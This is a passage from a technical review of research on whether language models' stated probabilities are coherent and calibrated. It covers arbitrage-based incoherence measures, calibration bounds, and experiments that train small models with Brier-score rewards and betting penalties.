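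In the toy case, such a penalty constrains y, which the log score did not. Starting from x = 0.7 and y = 0.5, the penalty alone lowers both numbers equally, to 0.6 and 0.4. The summed Brier score falls by 0.02 whether the claim is true or false, but x has moved away from the correct value of 0.7. If training combines the penalty with the log score for x, the best values are x = 0.7 and y = 0.3. The model's answer about the negation then reflects what it has learned about the claim, even though training never scores the negation. Without the log score, answers of 0.5 and 0.5 or of 0.01 and 0.99 would satisfy the penalty equally well.

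### Rival predictions

These premises lead to different expectations, which experiments can check.

1. If accuracy is the main source of coherence, purely pretrained models should already be fairly coherent about claims that are common in text. If exploitation is the main source, coherence should appear only after training in which inconsistent choices are costly.
2. Accuracy pressure should leave the most incoherence among claims that training rarely scores, such as unusual negations. Exploitation pressure should leave the most wherever bettors seldom look, however common the claims are.
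3. If models mainly simulate authors, their answers should differ more between wordings than within one wording, especially on disputed claims, and larger models should show the same gap. If models instead learn to estimate what is true, the gap should shrink as they improve.
4. On the accuracy account, training on a proper score for stated probabilities should improve coherence even if nobody checks for it, whereas a right-or-wrong reward should not reliably do so. On the betting account, neither should help unless inconsistency itself leads to losses.
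5. A penalty on sure losses should make answers coherent without any information about the truth, but it may leave them uninformative or confidently wrong. Adding a proper score should prevent this.
6. Dragonevskiy predicts that training against bets on small groups of claims will carry over to new claims with the same logical pattern, but not to patterns that involve more claims. Improvements that come from more accurate predictions have no reason to stop at that boundary.
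7. If exploitation mainly teaches agents to refuse bad combinations of bets, they should stop losing money while the probabilities they state remain incoherent.
8. Goldstein expects that a model can make its separate answers coherent only by becoming worse at predicting text. Training that achieved coherence without this cost would count against his view.

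## How coherent current language models are

Several of these predictions concern models that nobody trained to be coherent. Researchers test these predictions by asking the models about logically related events and comparing the answers.

An early test found a clear pattern in language models' errors. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 and three other models of the time for probabilities involving 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. For any events A and B, the probabilities of A and of B should have the same sum as those of "A and B" and "A or B". On average, the models' answers came close to this. But their probabilities for A and for "B but not A" added up to more than their probability for "A or B", which should equal that sum.

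People make the same errors, possibly because they start from coherent estimates and then move each one towards 0.5. Suppose the starting estimates are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B but not A" and 0.5 for "A or B". Moving each a fifth of the way to 0.5 gives 0.34, 0.26 and 0.5, so the first two add up to 0.6 instead of 0.5. In the comparison with two probabilities on each side, the shifts cancel. Larger models made smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent.

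### Incoherence varies more than accuracy

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a broader test of 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The 14 events tested were four basic ranges and combinations of them. The researchers asked about each event in a separate session and repeated the test for 100 pairs of stock and date.

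The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. To make a typical set of Mistral's answers coherent, at least one answer would have to change by about 20 percentage points. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between the two measures.

Brier scores vary so little mainly because stock returns are hard to predict. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only this would score about 0.205. The dominance theorem gives a rough estimate of how much incoherence adds to the Brier score. When the arbitrage profit is 0.199, moving to the nearest coherent answers guarantees an improvement of 0.003 to 0.04 in the average score, depending on how many answers have to change. When the profit is 0.002, the guaranteed improvement is at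 most 0.000004. Incoherence could therefore explain much of the gap between the best and worst models, but hardly any of the differences among the most coherent ones.

### The effect of the prompt

GPT-OSS-120B's answers became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all 14 events at once, with remaining errors about as large as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but asking about pairs of events with looser logical connections made the answers less coherent. The model can evidently make its answers coherent when given all the questions, as Goldstein's account allows, but it doesn't work out the related answers when given only one.

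Random variation explains little of this model's incoherence. The model gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs reduced incoherence only slightly. Logical structure mattered more. Incoherence rose when the researchers kept the number of questions fixed but chose events with closer logical links across two stocks or two days.

Irrelevant remarks could increase the arbitrage profit about tenfold. A user's optimism about the stock and the comment "my gut says the probability is around 70%" were the most harmful, but even a mention of morning coffee had an effect. The 70% comment may be harmful because it moves every answer towards 70%, which would make the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to more than 1. Still, a tenfold increase from 0.002 is only 0.02, far below Mistral's profit without any such remark.

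Adding a summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but adding the company's name, a news headline or instructions for making the forecast made them less coherent.

### Do coherent models forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues found a similar link between coherence and accuracy in models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, then generated related questions to test whether forecasts followed ten rules of probability. Forecasters that were more inconsistent overall tended to have worse Brier scores, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure of inconsistency.

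The correlation between the arbitrage measure and the Brier score varied widely by rule. For the rule that P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B), it was 0.92 on market questions. For the rule about negations, it was 0.60 on market questions but −0.36 on news questions. Even the best reasoning models of the time often failed these tests. On market questions, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule 58% of the time at least as badly as a forecaster with a credence of 0.5 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation.

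Better models may be both more coherent and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't show that making a model more coherent will make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusting its answers to remove the arbitrage opportunity. This made the forecasts more consistent with the rule used to adjust them, but didn't reliably make them more consistent with other rules or more accurate. The result is compatible with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score over the related questions, not a better answer to the original one. For example, lowering credences of 0.6 in both rain and no rain to 0.5 each makes the answer about rain worse if it rains.

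Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, found that accuracy and coherence can rank models differently. They wrote 1,000 small problems that state all the relevant counts and likelihoods, so every question has an exact correct probability. The models they tested included Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Kev, an open model with the same purpose. Kev was slightly more accurate when the models had to divide probability among all the categories in a single request. But when the models were asked separately about an event and its negation, the sum of Kev's two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev.

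The request on which Kev did better forces the probabilities to add up to 1, which helps explain this reversal. With separate questions, incoherence puts a lower limit on the error. If a model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to 1.51, the two errors must total at least 0.51, whatever the correct answer is. Kev's average error on these questions was therefore at least 0.25. Jev was also more accurate when both models gave the probability of a single event, with an average error of 0.19 compared with Kev's 0.29.

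A second reversal, which is harder to explain away, appeared when Chen and Li asked about the same event once as a yes-or-no question and once as a choice between two options. Jev's two answers differed by 0.19 on average and Kev's by only 0.06, although Jev was more accurate on these questions. The average error of two answers about the same event must be at least half the difference between them. This minimum is about half of Jev's error but only a tenth of Kev's, because Kev was usually wrong in the same way both times.

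A model's agreement with itself is thus weak evidence that it is accurate. Andrews and Sarkar's results are better evidence about general-purpose models than Chen and Li's. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models from many developers, while Chen and Li's main comparison had four configurations, three of them from related 4-billion-parameter models. But all of Andrews and Sarkar's questions were about stock returns.

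### What incoherence reveals about calibration

Incoherence can sometimes prove that a model is miscalibrated even when the outcomes are unknown. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, works out how much it can prove, measuring calibration separately for each question. If the answers to a question are calibrated, their average equals the frequency of the event. Frequencies obey the laws of probability, so calibrated answers to a set of related questions must be coherent on average, even if the answers on a particular day are not.

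Suppose a forecaster's credences take the following four pairs of values equally often.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 5/4 |

The average credence is 1/2 for both rain and no rain, so the averages are coherent. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecaster is certain of rain, so that the credences in rain are always right. The credence of 1/2 in no rain is also calibrated, since half of those days are dry. A forecaster who had only the first two pairs of credences would therefore be perfectly calibrated on both questions but incoherent every day.

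The credences in no rain are miscalibrated in the last two pairs. It is always dry when that credence is 3/4 and always rains when it is 1/4, so each is off by 1/4. These errors affect one of the two questions on half of the days, which makes the average calibration error 1/16. Kato proves that no other pattern of weather would make it smaller, so an observer who sees only the credences can be sure that the error is at least 1/16.

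The average distance from coherence is 3/16, three times as large, but the credences don't prove a calibration error of that size. The distance is a valid lower limit on the error only for a stricter kind of calibration, in which each credence must match how often its event occurs on days with the same pair of credences.

A model's answers can be coherent but poorly calibrated, just as a forecaster can be coherent while nearly certain of rain in a desert. We also can't tell from incoherence alone which question has the wrong answers. If a model's probabilities for "the customer wants a refund" and "the customer doesn't want a refund" add up to 1.19 on average, the error could be in its answers to either question.

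Kato then tested four models, including Jev, on classifying news stories and encyclopedia entries. Without using the correct labels, the method showed miscalibration in all seven combinations of model and task that reached the final test, with 95% confidence that all seven results hold together. The lower limits on calibration error ranged from 0.029 for Jev on news stories to 0.194 for Qwen3.5-4B on encyclopedia entries. These limits were between about half and nine-tenths of the calibration errors estimated from the labels, so in these cases much of the miscalibration could be detected from incoherence.

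Better calibration doesn't necessarily bring coherence. Matta and colleagues tested models on two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born, and estimated the models' confidence from 16 sampled answers. They argue that a model should be at least as confident in its answer after being told who the director is as it was before. But Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking became less confident on 31% of the questions.

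This figure probably overstates the model's incoherence. A model that misidentifies the director may be sure of the wrong person's birthplace and unsure of the real director's, which is coherent. Chance also matters, because a frequency estimated from 16 samples has a standard error of up to 0.125. Misidentifying the director also affects the researchers' test of the product rule, which compares confidence in the whole answer with the product of the confidences in its two steps.

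Results are mixed on whether better calibration comes with better coherence. Matta and colleagues conclude in their abstract that common ways to improve calibration leave incoherence unchanged. But asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and its deviation from the product rule by 41%, while barely changing its sensitivity to paraphrasing. A version of Llama 3.1 70B with additional training on human preferences had a lower calibration error than the original (0.325 versus 0.365) but deviated 15% more from the product rule.

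### Coherence through extreme confidence

A model can pass many tests of coherence by being nearly certain of everything. When Matta and colleagues asked Qwen to state its confidence as a number, it failed the two-step test on only 4.9% of questions, because almost all the numbers it gave were close to 1. A model that is certain of both steps and of the whole answer satisfies the product rule. But Qwen's confidences in rival answers to the same question, which should add up to 1, were off by about 5 in total on average, because it was nearly certain of several incompatible answers.

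Dragonevskiy found the same problem in token probabilities. He tested four small models on claims about real and invented places and people, using several question formats. The table compares incoherence within formats with the profit a bettor could make by trading the same claim between two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English.

| Model | Median incoherence within formats | Average profit between two formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 |
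|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A profit of 0.25 means the model's two probabilities differ by 0.5. Incoherence across phrasings was therefore often large, even in models that looked coherent within a format. The medians within formats also hide some failures. For Qwen2.5-7B, the median incoherence between a claim and its negation was 0.038 in the Russian format and 0.105 in the English one.

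The low medians of the larger Qwen models result at least partly from extreme confidence. On a scale where 0 means a probability of 50% and 1 means certainty, Qwen2.5-7B was close to 1 on almost every kind of question. SmolLM3-3B was much more confident about real subjects than invented ones, as a sensible forecaster would be. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent improvement with size is just increasing confidence.

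Extreme confidence can also make incoherence worse when a model contradicts itself. Qwen2.5-7B was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and people's relative ages. But its median incoherence was 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, close to the maximum of 0.5. A score that high requires near-certainty in two answers that can't both be right.

Dragonevskiy's theorem predicts differences between wordings when the people who wrote the training text disagree. These results fit the theorem only partly. The gaps between formats are large and don't shrink steadily as models get larger, but people rarely disagree about the lengths of rivers, and the worst errors look more like ignorance than imitation of writers with different opinions. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the two formats are in different languages.

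The measurements can also be wrong. Dragonevskiy had to discard his first run because a Cyrillic letter labelling one option was also the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed some answers. The error showed up in the bets between formats, but not in an earlier check that the model was giving valid answers.

### Stated probabilities and chosen bets

Capable models' decisions fit their stated probabilities, and they also stay fairly consistent when the same choice is described in different ways. Smolin and Wilder described equivalent decisions in three ways. A model might be told to act if the probability exceeded 33%, told to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet at odds of 2 to 1. An agent that maximises expected value would use the same threshold each time. The researchers fitted a statistical model to choices under two of these framings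 in two subject areas, then used it to predict choices under the third framing in the third area. For the most capable language models, it explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate.

Reasoning before acting may also make agents' actions fit their beliefs better. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) compares agents' actions with the best actions given their decoded beliefs and inferred preferences. After reasoning, the mismatch fell from 0.467 to 0.268, 0.514 to 0.288 and 0.316 to 0.199 in three sets of tasks. The decoded beliefs also became less certain.

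Inconsistent probabilities can still lead to conflicting decisions. In one of Chen and Li's problems, the correct probability was about 0.69. Jev gave 0.84 to the yes-or-no version and 0.97 to the version with two options. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for declining to answer, a program should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 0.9. Following this rule, it would decline given Jev's first probability but say yes given the second, and saying yes has an expected penalty of 0.31. Switching between the two versions changed the decision on 33% of the problems.

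Averaging the two answers removes the inconsistency and gives a better expected Brier score than picking one of them at random. But it doesn't guarantee better decisions. With the same penalties, averaging gave Jev an expected loss of 0.0989, slightly more than the 0.0965 from using the yes-or-no answer alone. Averaging can do worse even than a random pick, as it did for Kev when the penalty for declining was 0.20. By Schervish's theorem, the Brier score averages losses over many possible decisions, so it can improve while the loss from one of them rises.

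### Forecasting accuracy and trading profit

Prediction markets test beliefs against prices that other people set. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that evaluates models' probability forecasts and the return from betting on them. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models trade with real money.

Accuracy and profit can rank forecasters differently because profit depends on how a forecast differs from the market price. Suppose every contract costs 0.5, but half the events have a true probability of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. A forecaster who copies the market price has an expected Brier score of 0.25 and makes no profit. A second forecaster says 0.9 for the more likely events and 0.1 for the others. Their expected Brier score is worse, at 0.33, but they buy the underpriced contracts and sell the overpriced ones, making an average profit of 0.1 on each.

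Whether the second forecaster profits steadily or is nearly ruined also depends on the size of the bets. If a probability of 0.9 were correct, staking 80% of their money each time would give the fastest long-run growth. Since the true probability is 0.6, that strategy would typically shrink their money by about a quarter per bet.

Early trading experiments confirm that results depend on the trading strategy. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and found that rules for selecting trades, setting their size and limiting risk substantially improved results, though the sample was modest. Arora and Malpani's *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) simulated trading with historical market data and found that traders without a careful strategy could do poorly because of fees and losing contracts.

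Coherent traders can suffer such losses too, so the losses are not Dutch books. A model's trading return is therefore a poor measure of its coherence. Training a model on that return would mainly reward it for knowing more than the market and managing its money well.

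## Training experiments that reward accuracy or penalise exploitable bets

Coherence and accuracy tend to go together in finished models, but finding out which kind of training produces coherence requires changing the training and measuring the result. Two groups have trained small open models to state accurate probabilities, and Dragonevskiy has trained them with a penalty on the profit a bettor could guarantee.

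### Scoring stated confidence

If a reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a model has no reason to state its confidence honestly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty on the model's stated confidence from the usual reward. A model that states confidence q then earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

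p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence to state is therefore p, and the best answer to give is the one most likely to be right. The log score doesn't work here because it can make a deliberately wrong answer the better choice. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with confidence 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with confidence 0 would earn 0.

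Damani and colleagues used the new reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the relevant paragraphs. The model's accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for a version trained on the right-or-wrong reward, but its calibration error was only 0.03, compared with 0.37. On six unfamiliar datasets, the right-or-wrong reward raised calibration error from the original model's 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward lowered it to 0.21. Prompting the right-or-wrong version to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error on the training task only from 0.37 to 0.34. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the new reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

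The researchers also tested a form of coherence that the reward didn't directly target. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the model's average confidence in each distinct answer. At most one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. On the training task, the totals clustered around 1. On unfamiliar tasks they were often above 1, but closer to 1 than the totals for the version trained with a right-or-wrong reward.

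This supports the accuracy account, which predicts that a proper score will improve coherence even if nobody checks for coherence. But the test is weak, because if a model's confidence in each answer is calibrated, the totals can't average more than 1, for the same reason that Kato's calibrated forecaster must be coherent on average. So the totals add little to the calibration result, and they don't show how the model would treat a negation or a rewording.

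### Better forecasts, worse negations

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested more kinds of coherence. They generated about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and trained Qwen3-8B to give an answer and a probability.

Chandak and colleagues first found that the reward used by Damani and colleagues discourages guessing on hard questions. An answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01, hardly more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with confidence 0. A model trained on this reward answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. They therefore added an extra point for each right answer, which raised the expected reward for the same guess to 0.11. "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4%.

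They tested the final model on the ten rules of probability from Paleka and colleagues, using questions about events up to 2028. The table shows some of the results, measured by the guaranteed gain in log score.

| Rule | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the probability of "A and B" | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| If A entails B, A is no more probable than B | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
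| Paraphrases get equal probabilities | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| A claim and its negation sum to 1 | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| Average of all ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The paper's main text gives the overall improvement as 44%, but its detailed results support only 15%. Without the negation rule, the improvement would have been 25%. Consistency on negations got worse, by an amount comparable to credences in both a claim and its negation rising from 0.6 to about 0.62.

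The overall improvement again supports the accuracy account, because the reward didn't depend on consistency. The result for negations also fits that account's prediction that incoherence will persist among claims that training rarely scores. Nearly all the training questions were open-ended, mostly asking for a name or a place, and only 2,000 of about 54,000 were yes-or-no questions like those in the consistency test. In a separate experiment, training on open-ended questions alone didn't improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions.

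This could explain why negations failed to improve, but not why they got worse. The model may have learned to be less confident in general, because most guesses about open-ended news questions are wrong and the reward therefore favours low probabilities. If it also became less confident on yes-or-no questions, it might give both a claim and its negation too little probability. This is a conjecture, since the published averages don't show whether each pair's probabilities summed to more or less than 1.

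The comparison also includes only the original model and one trained version, with no version trained on accuracy alone, so the improvement could come from practice at forecasting rather than from the Brier part of the reward.

### Correcting answers without training

The betting argument gives a reason to target inconsistency directly. Paleka and colleagues did this by correcting GPT-4o mini's answers in up to four rounds, without changing the model's weights. These are the results on news questions after four rounds.

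| Rule used for the correction | Violation of that rule | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Total probability | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the rule it targeted. But correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and increased violations of the rule for "A and B" from 0.006 to 0.035. Correcting for paraphrases or total probability (the rule that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts conditional on some other event and on its absence) slightly improved the Brier score.

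The dominance theorem guarantees an improvement only in the total score over the related answers, and only under the score used to choose the correction, so it is consistent with the loss of accuracy after the negation corrections. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.3. The correction used by Paleka and colleagues changes these to about 0.82 and 0.18, which improves the total log score by 0.067 whether or not the claim is true. If the claim is true, though, the Brier penalty on the claim itself rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Only the answer about the negation improves, and that answer doesn't count if only the original question is scored. If the claim is false, even the total Brier penalty rises, from 1.30 to 1.35, because the correction was chosen to improve the log score.

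The corrected forecasts can also remain incoherent. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a claim, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Correcting each answer against the next gives about 0.55 for the claim and 0.65 for the first paraphrase. These still differ because each correction used a different pair of questions.

Dragonevskiy also tried replacing the model's answers with the nearest coherent probabilities, without training, and counted how often the model gave the truth more than 0.5. On held-out claims, this correction raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of paraphrases. The theorem holds here too. If a model gives a true claim 0.55 in one wording and 0.35 in another, averaging them gives 0.45 in both. The total Brier penalty falls from 0.625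 to 0.605, but neither answer is now above 0.5.

Paleka and colleagues suggest training models on corrected forecasts, but warn that a model could learn to pass the tests without forecasting better. For example, a forecaster who answers 50% to every question satisfies the rules for negation, paraphrase and total probability.

### Training against a bettor

Training for coherence predates this work. Andrews reports that Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson showed in 2023 that self-training made language models more coherent when the training text was synthetic. In their method, which didn't involve a bettor, a model learns from its own output.

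In 2026, Dragonevskiy added a penalty for exploitable bets to a model's training. In his first experiment, he trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer yes-or-no questions about known facts. In half of the runs, the training loss also included the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from the model's probabilities. The bettor could trade a claim against its negation, or trade the same claim across two question formats, one in Russian and one in English. He ran the training four times with the penalty and four times without it, using different random seeds and the same data.

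Training on facts alone raised accuracy on new facts from 55% to 86%, but also raised the median profit from negations from 0.237 to 0.331. The task loss is a log score on the model's answers, so this is another case in which training with a proper score on some claims made a model less coherent about others.

Adding the betting penalty cut the profit from negations to 0.003 and the average profit between formats from 0.094 to 0.043. But average accuracy fell from 86% to 79% on facts, and from 95% to 70% on questions that require chaining comparisons. One run with the penalty was coherent and as accurate as the runs without it, while two others did no better than chance on the chained questions. Dragonevskiy found that when training failed, the model either gave everything a probability of 0.5 or gave extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the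 truth.

We would expect this weakness from the accuracy argument, since a penalty on sure losses doesn't favour true beliefs over false ones. The model was also learning some facts, but these were evidently not enough to keep the rest of its answers informative.

### Adding a Brier term

The second experiment added a Brier penalty on the claims used in the bets when their truth value was known. The penalty pulled the model's probability for a true claim towards 1 and for its negation towards 0, and did the reverse for a false claim. Claims about invented people and places had no penalty, because 0.5 is a reasonable probability for them.

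Across ten runs per version, the combined training averaged 85% accuracy on new facts, compared with 83% for training on facts alone. Eight of the ten runs passed Dragonevskiy's test for stability, and one of the other two narrowly failed.

After the first experiment, Dragonevskiy added the Brier term and reduced the weight of the betting penalty from 1 to 0.3. He also began saving each model at several points during training and keeping the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence. The lower weight probably wasn't essential, because four further runs with the original weight and the Brier term were also accurate. But choosing the best saved version could have hidden some failures, so the experiment doesn't show that the Brier term alone prevented failures.

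A later comparison separated the effects of the Brier term and the betting penalty on coherence.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Median profit from negations | Average profit between formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Facts and Brier term | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| Facts, Brier term and betting penalty | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

Without the betting penalty, the Brier term cut the profit from negations by a factor of 2.4, because it pushed the probabilities of a claim and its negation towards values that sum to 1. The betting penalty cut the remaining profit by a factor of about 80.

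When the same claim was put in different formats, the Brier term had no clear effect, and only the betting penalty helped. This is the best evidence so far that penalising inconsistency can do something that rewarding accuracy does not. It also fits Dragonevskiy's argument, based on his example of two authors, that removing differences between wordings requires a loss that compares the wordings.

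But the result doesn't directly confirm his theorem, which concerns models that predict what people write. The Brier term scored answers against the truth, and a model with a perfect score would give the same answer in both formats. This model still gave many claims intermediate probabilities, and its errors differed between formats. A more accurate model might therefore have a smaller gap between formats even without the betting penalty.

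### New claims, new wordings and new bettors

Dragonevskiy tested the models on claims that weren't in the training data, so they hadn't simply memorised consistent answers. The benefits also appeared in a second model, the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini. Across six runs per version, the combined training cut the average profit from negations from 0.221 to 0.076 and the average profit between formats from 0.125 to 0.061. Accuracy on facts was 82%, compared with 78% for training on facts alone.

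The trained Phi model also handled a new phrase for negation. It was trained with a phrase meaning "it is not the case that". When it was tested with a phrase meaning "it is false that", the median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for the model trained on facts alone. The profit with the training phrase was practically zero, so a small part of the improvement was specific to that wording.

Dragonevskiy predicted that training against bets on two claims wouldn't improve coherence among three. In the first experiment, this training had no clear effect on claims joined by "and", but it did affect chains of comparisons, such as whether one mountain is higher than a second and the second higher than a third. In the second experiment, training on facts alone raised the average profit from these chains from 0.004 to 0.020, while the combined training lowered it to 0.0015 and did better than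 facts alone in all ten runs. These profits are small, but they are evidence against a strict boundary between two claims and three. Dragonevskiy suggests that coherence spreads to other claims that use the same words, such as "higher than".

He also replaced the original bettor, which had the best bets built in, with a small network that had to find them. The network divided its money among eight bets, four of which were decoys based on false logical relationships. During training, the share it put on genuine bets rose from about 50% to 75%. The language model became about as coherent as it had with the original bettor, although its accuracy on chained questions was only 74%. A bettor can therefore learn where a model is exploitable, at least when someone supplies a short list of possible bets. In ordinary text, it would also have to find the logical relationships.

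### Failures at 7 billion parameters

The same settings were less reliable for Qwen2.5-7B. In four runs, the combined training lowered the profit from negations from 0.118 to zero, but the profit between formats fell only from 0.059 to 0.030, just short of Dragonevskiy's target of halving it. One run's accuracy on facts fell to 51%, another run narrowly failed the stability test, and the remaining two scored 79% and 83%. The training therefore didn't meet his requirement that accuracy shouldn't fall.

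Halving the betting penalty's weight prevented the collapse, as did increasing the Brier term's weight. All four new runs, two with each change, were 76% to 80% accurate on facts and at least 98% accurate on chained questions. This suggests that larger models need different settings, but two runs per setting are too few to tell how often the training would fail.

A profit near zero also doesn't mean that the 7-billion-parameter model has sensible degrees of belief. Even before this training, it was nearly certain of almost everything. Testing whether such confidence is justified would require a measure of calibration, because answers of 0.99 and 0.6 count the same towards accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

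All of Dragonevskiy's training and test claims also come from similar templates. He set the criteria for success before each experiment, but kept them in his own files instead of submitting them to an outside registry.

### Penalties and actual losses

In these experiments, a program calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the models' probabilities, and training adjusted the models' weights to reduce it. The models never placed bets themselves. The results show that penalising exploitable probabilities can make them more coherent, but not that an agent would become coherent by losing money to rivals, which Omohundro's argument requires. Such an agent might instead learn to refuse suspicious combinations of bets without changing its probabilities, whereas refusing bets can't reduce a penalty calculated directly from the probabilities.

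The combined training made separate answers much more coherent without reducing the smaller models' accuracy on facts. This counts somewhat against Goldstein's claim that a model can make its separate answers coherent only by becoming worse at predicting text. But accuracy on facts is not the same as skill at predicting text. A direct test would compare the models' pretraining loss before and after the training.

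### Proposals for larger systems

Andrews had proposed using the guaranteed profit as a training penalty in 2026 but ran no experiments. Dragonevskiy's work is a partial test of this idea, because his bettor could trade only two claims at a time, whereas Andrews's penalty covers every bet on a whole set of related events. Andrews also suggests including several descriptions of the same event, so that a model is penalised if its probabilities change with the wording, and having a second model look for questions that expose incoherence.

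He proposes similar penalties for choices. One involves presenting a model with different prices and budgets and measuring how far its purchases are from those of an agent with consistent preferences. Unlike the penalty on probabilities, this would address money pumps. But he stresses that a model could satisfy all these tests and still have terrible beliefs and goals.

Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit as a reward for a whole group of answers. GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all the related questions together, so they think training could encourage models to consider related events even when asked about only one. The reward would also be less noisy than one estimated by another model, because the profit can be calculated exactly.

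According to Andrews, Pres, Li and colleagues argue in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) that many goals for language models amount to consistency between answers to related prompts, and that developers should train for this consistency directly. The coherence theorems make the proposal more precise by specifying which relationships must hold between probabilities. Pres and other colleagues have since developed Self-CTRL, a training method that Dragonevskiy describes as rewarding agreement between samples rather than coherence across related claims. It therefore doesn't test the betting penalty. Andrews also mentions a 2025 proposal by Lee and colleagues to add consistency rewards when training forecasters.

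### Would frontier models respond in the same way?

The language models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. The calculations behind the rewards apply to a model of any size. For instance, the reward used by Damani and colleagues is highest when a model gives the answer it considers most likely and reports its true confidence in that answer. But it is an assumption that training would bring a frontier model close to that optimum, or that getting close to it would make the model's answers to other questions coherent.

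The benefits of rewarding accuracy seem more likely to carry over than the worsening of negations. Rewarding accuracy improved calibration in two generations of Qwen models, on both factual questions and forecasts. Chandak and colleagues also improved the accuracy and Brier scores of Llama and Gemma models. Larger models would therefore probably benefit somewhat too. The worsening of negations may depend on the unusual mix of training questions, and a developer who included more yes-or-no questions and their negations might avoid it.

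The betting penalty is further from practical use in frontier models. Dragonevskiy read the probabilities from the first word of a direct answer, so training could adjust the weights to reduce the profit directly. Frontier models usually reason at length before stating a probability, so training them with the penalty would probably require reinforcement learning on groups of answers, as Andrews and Sarkar suggest. The failures at 7 billion parameters also show that even a moderate increase in size can upset the balance between coherence and accuracy.

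Larger models may also gain less from a penalty that compares answers only within one question format. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, was already close to coherent on questions about stock returns. But some irrelevant remarks made it much less coherent, so a more useful penalty might compare answers to the same question with and without such remarks.
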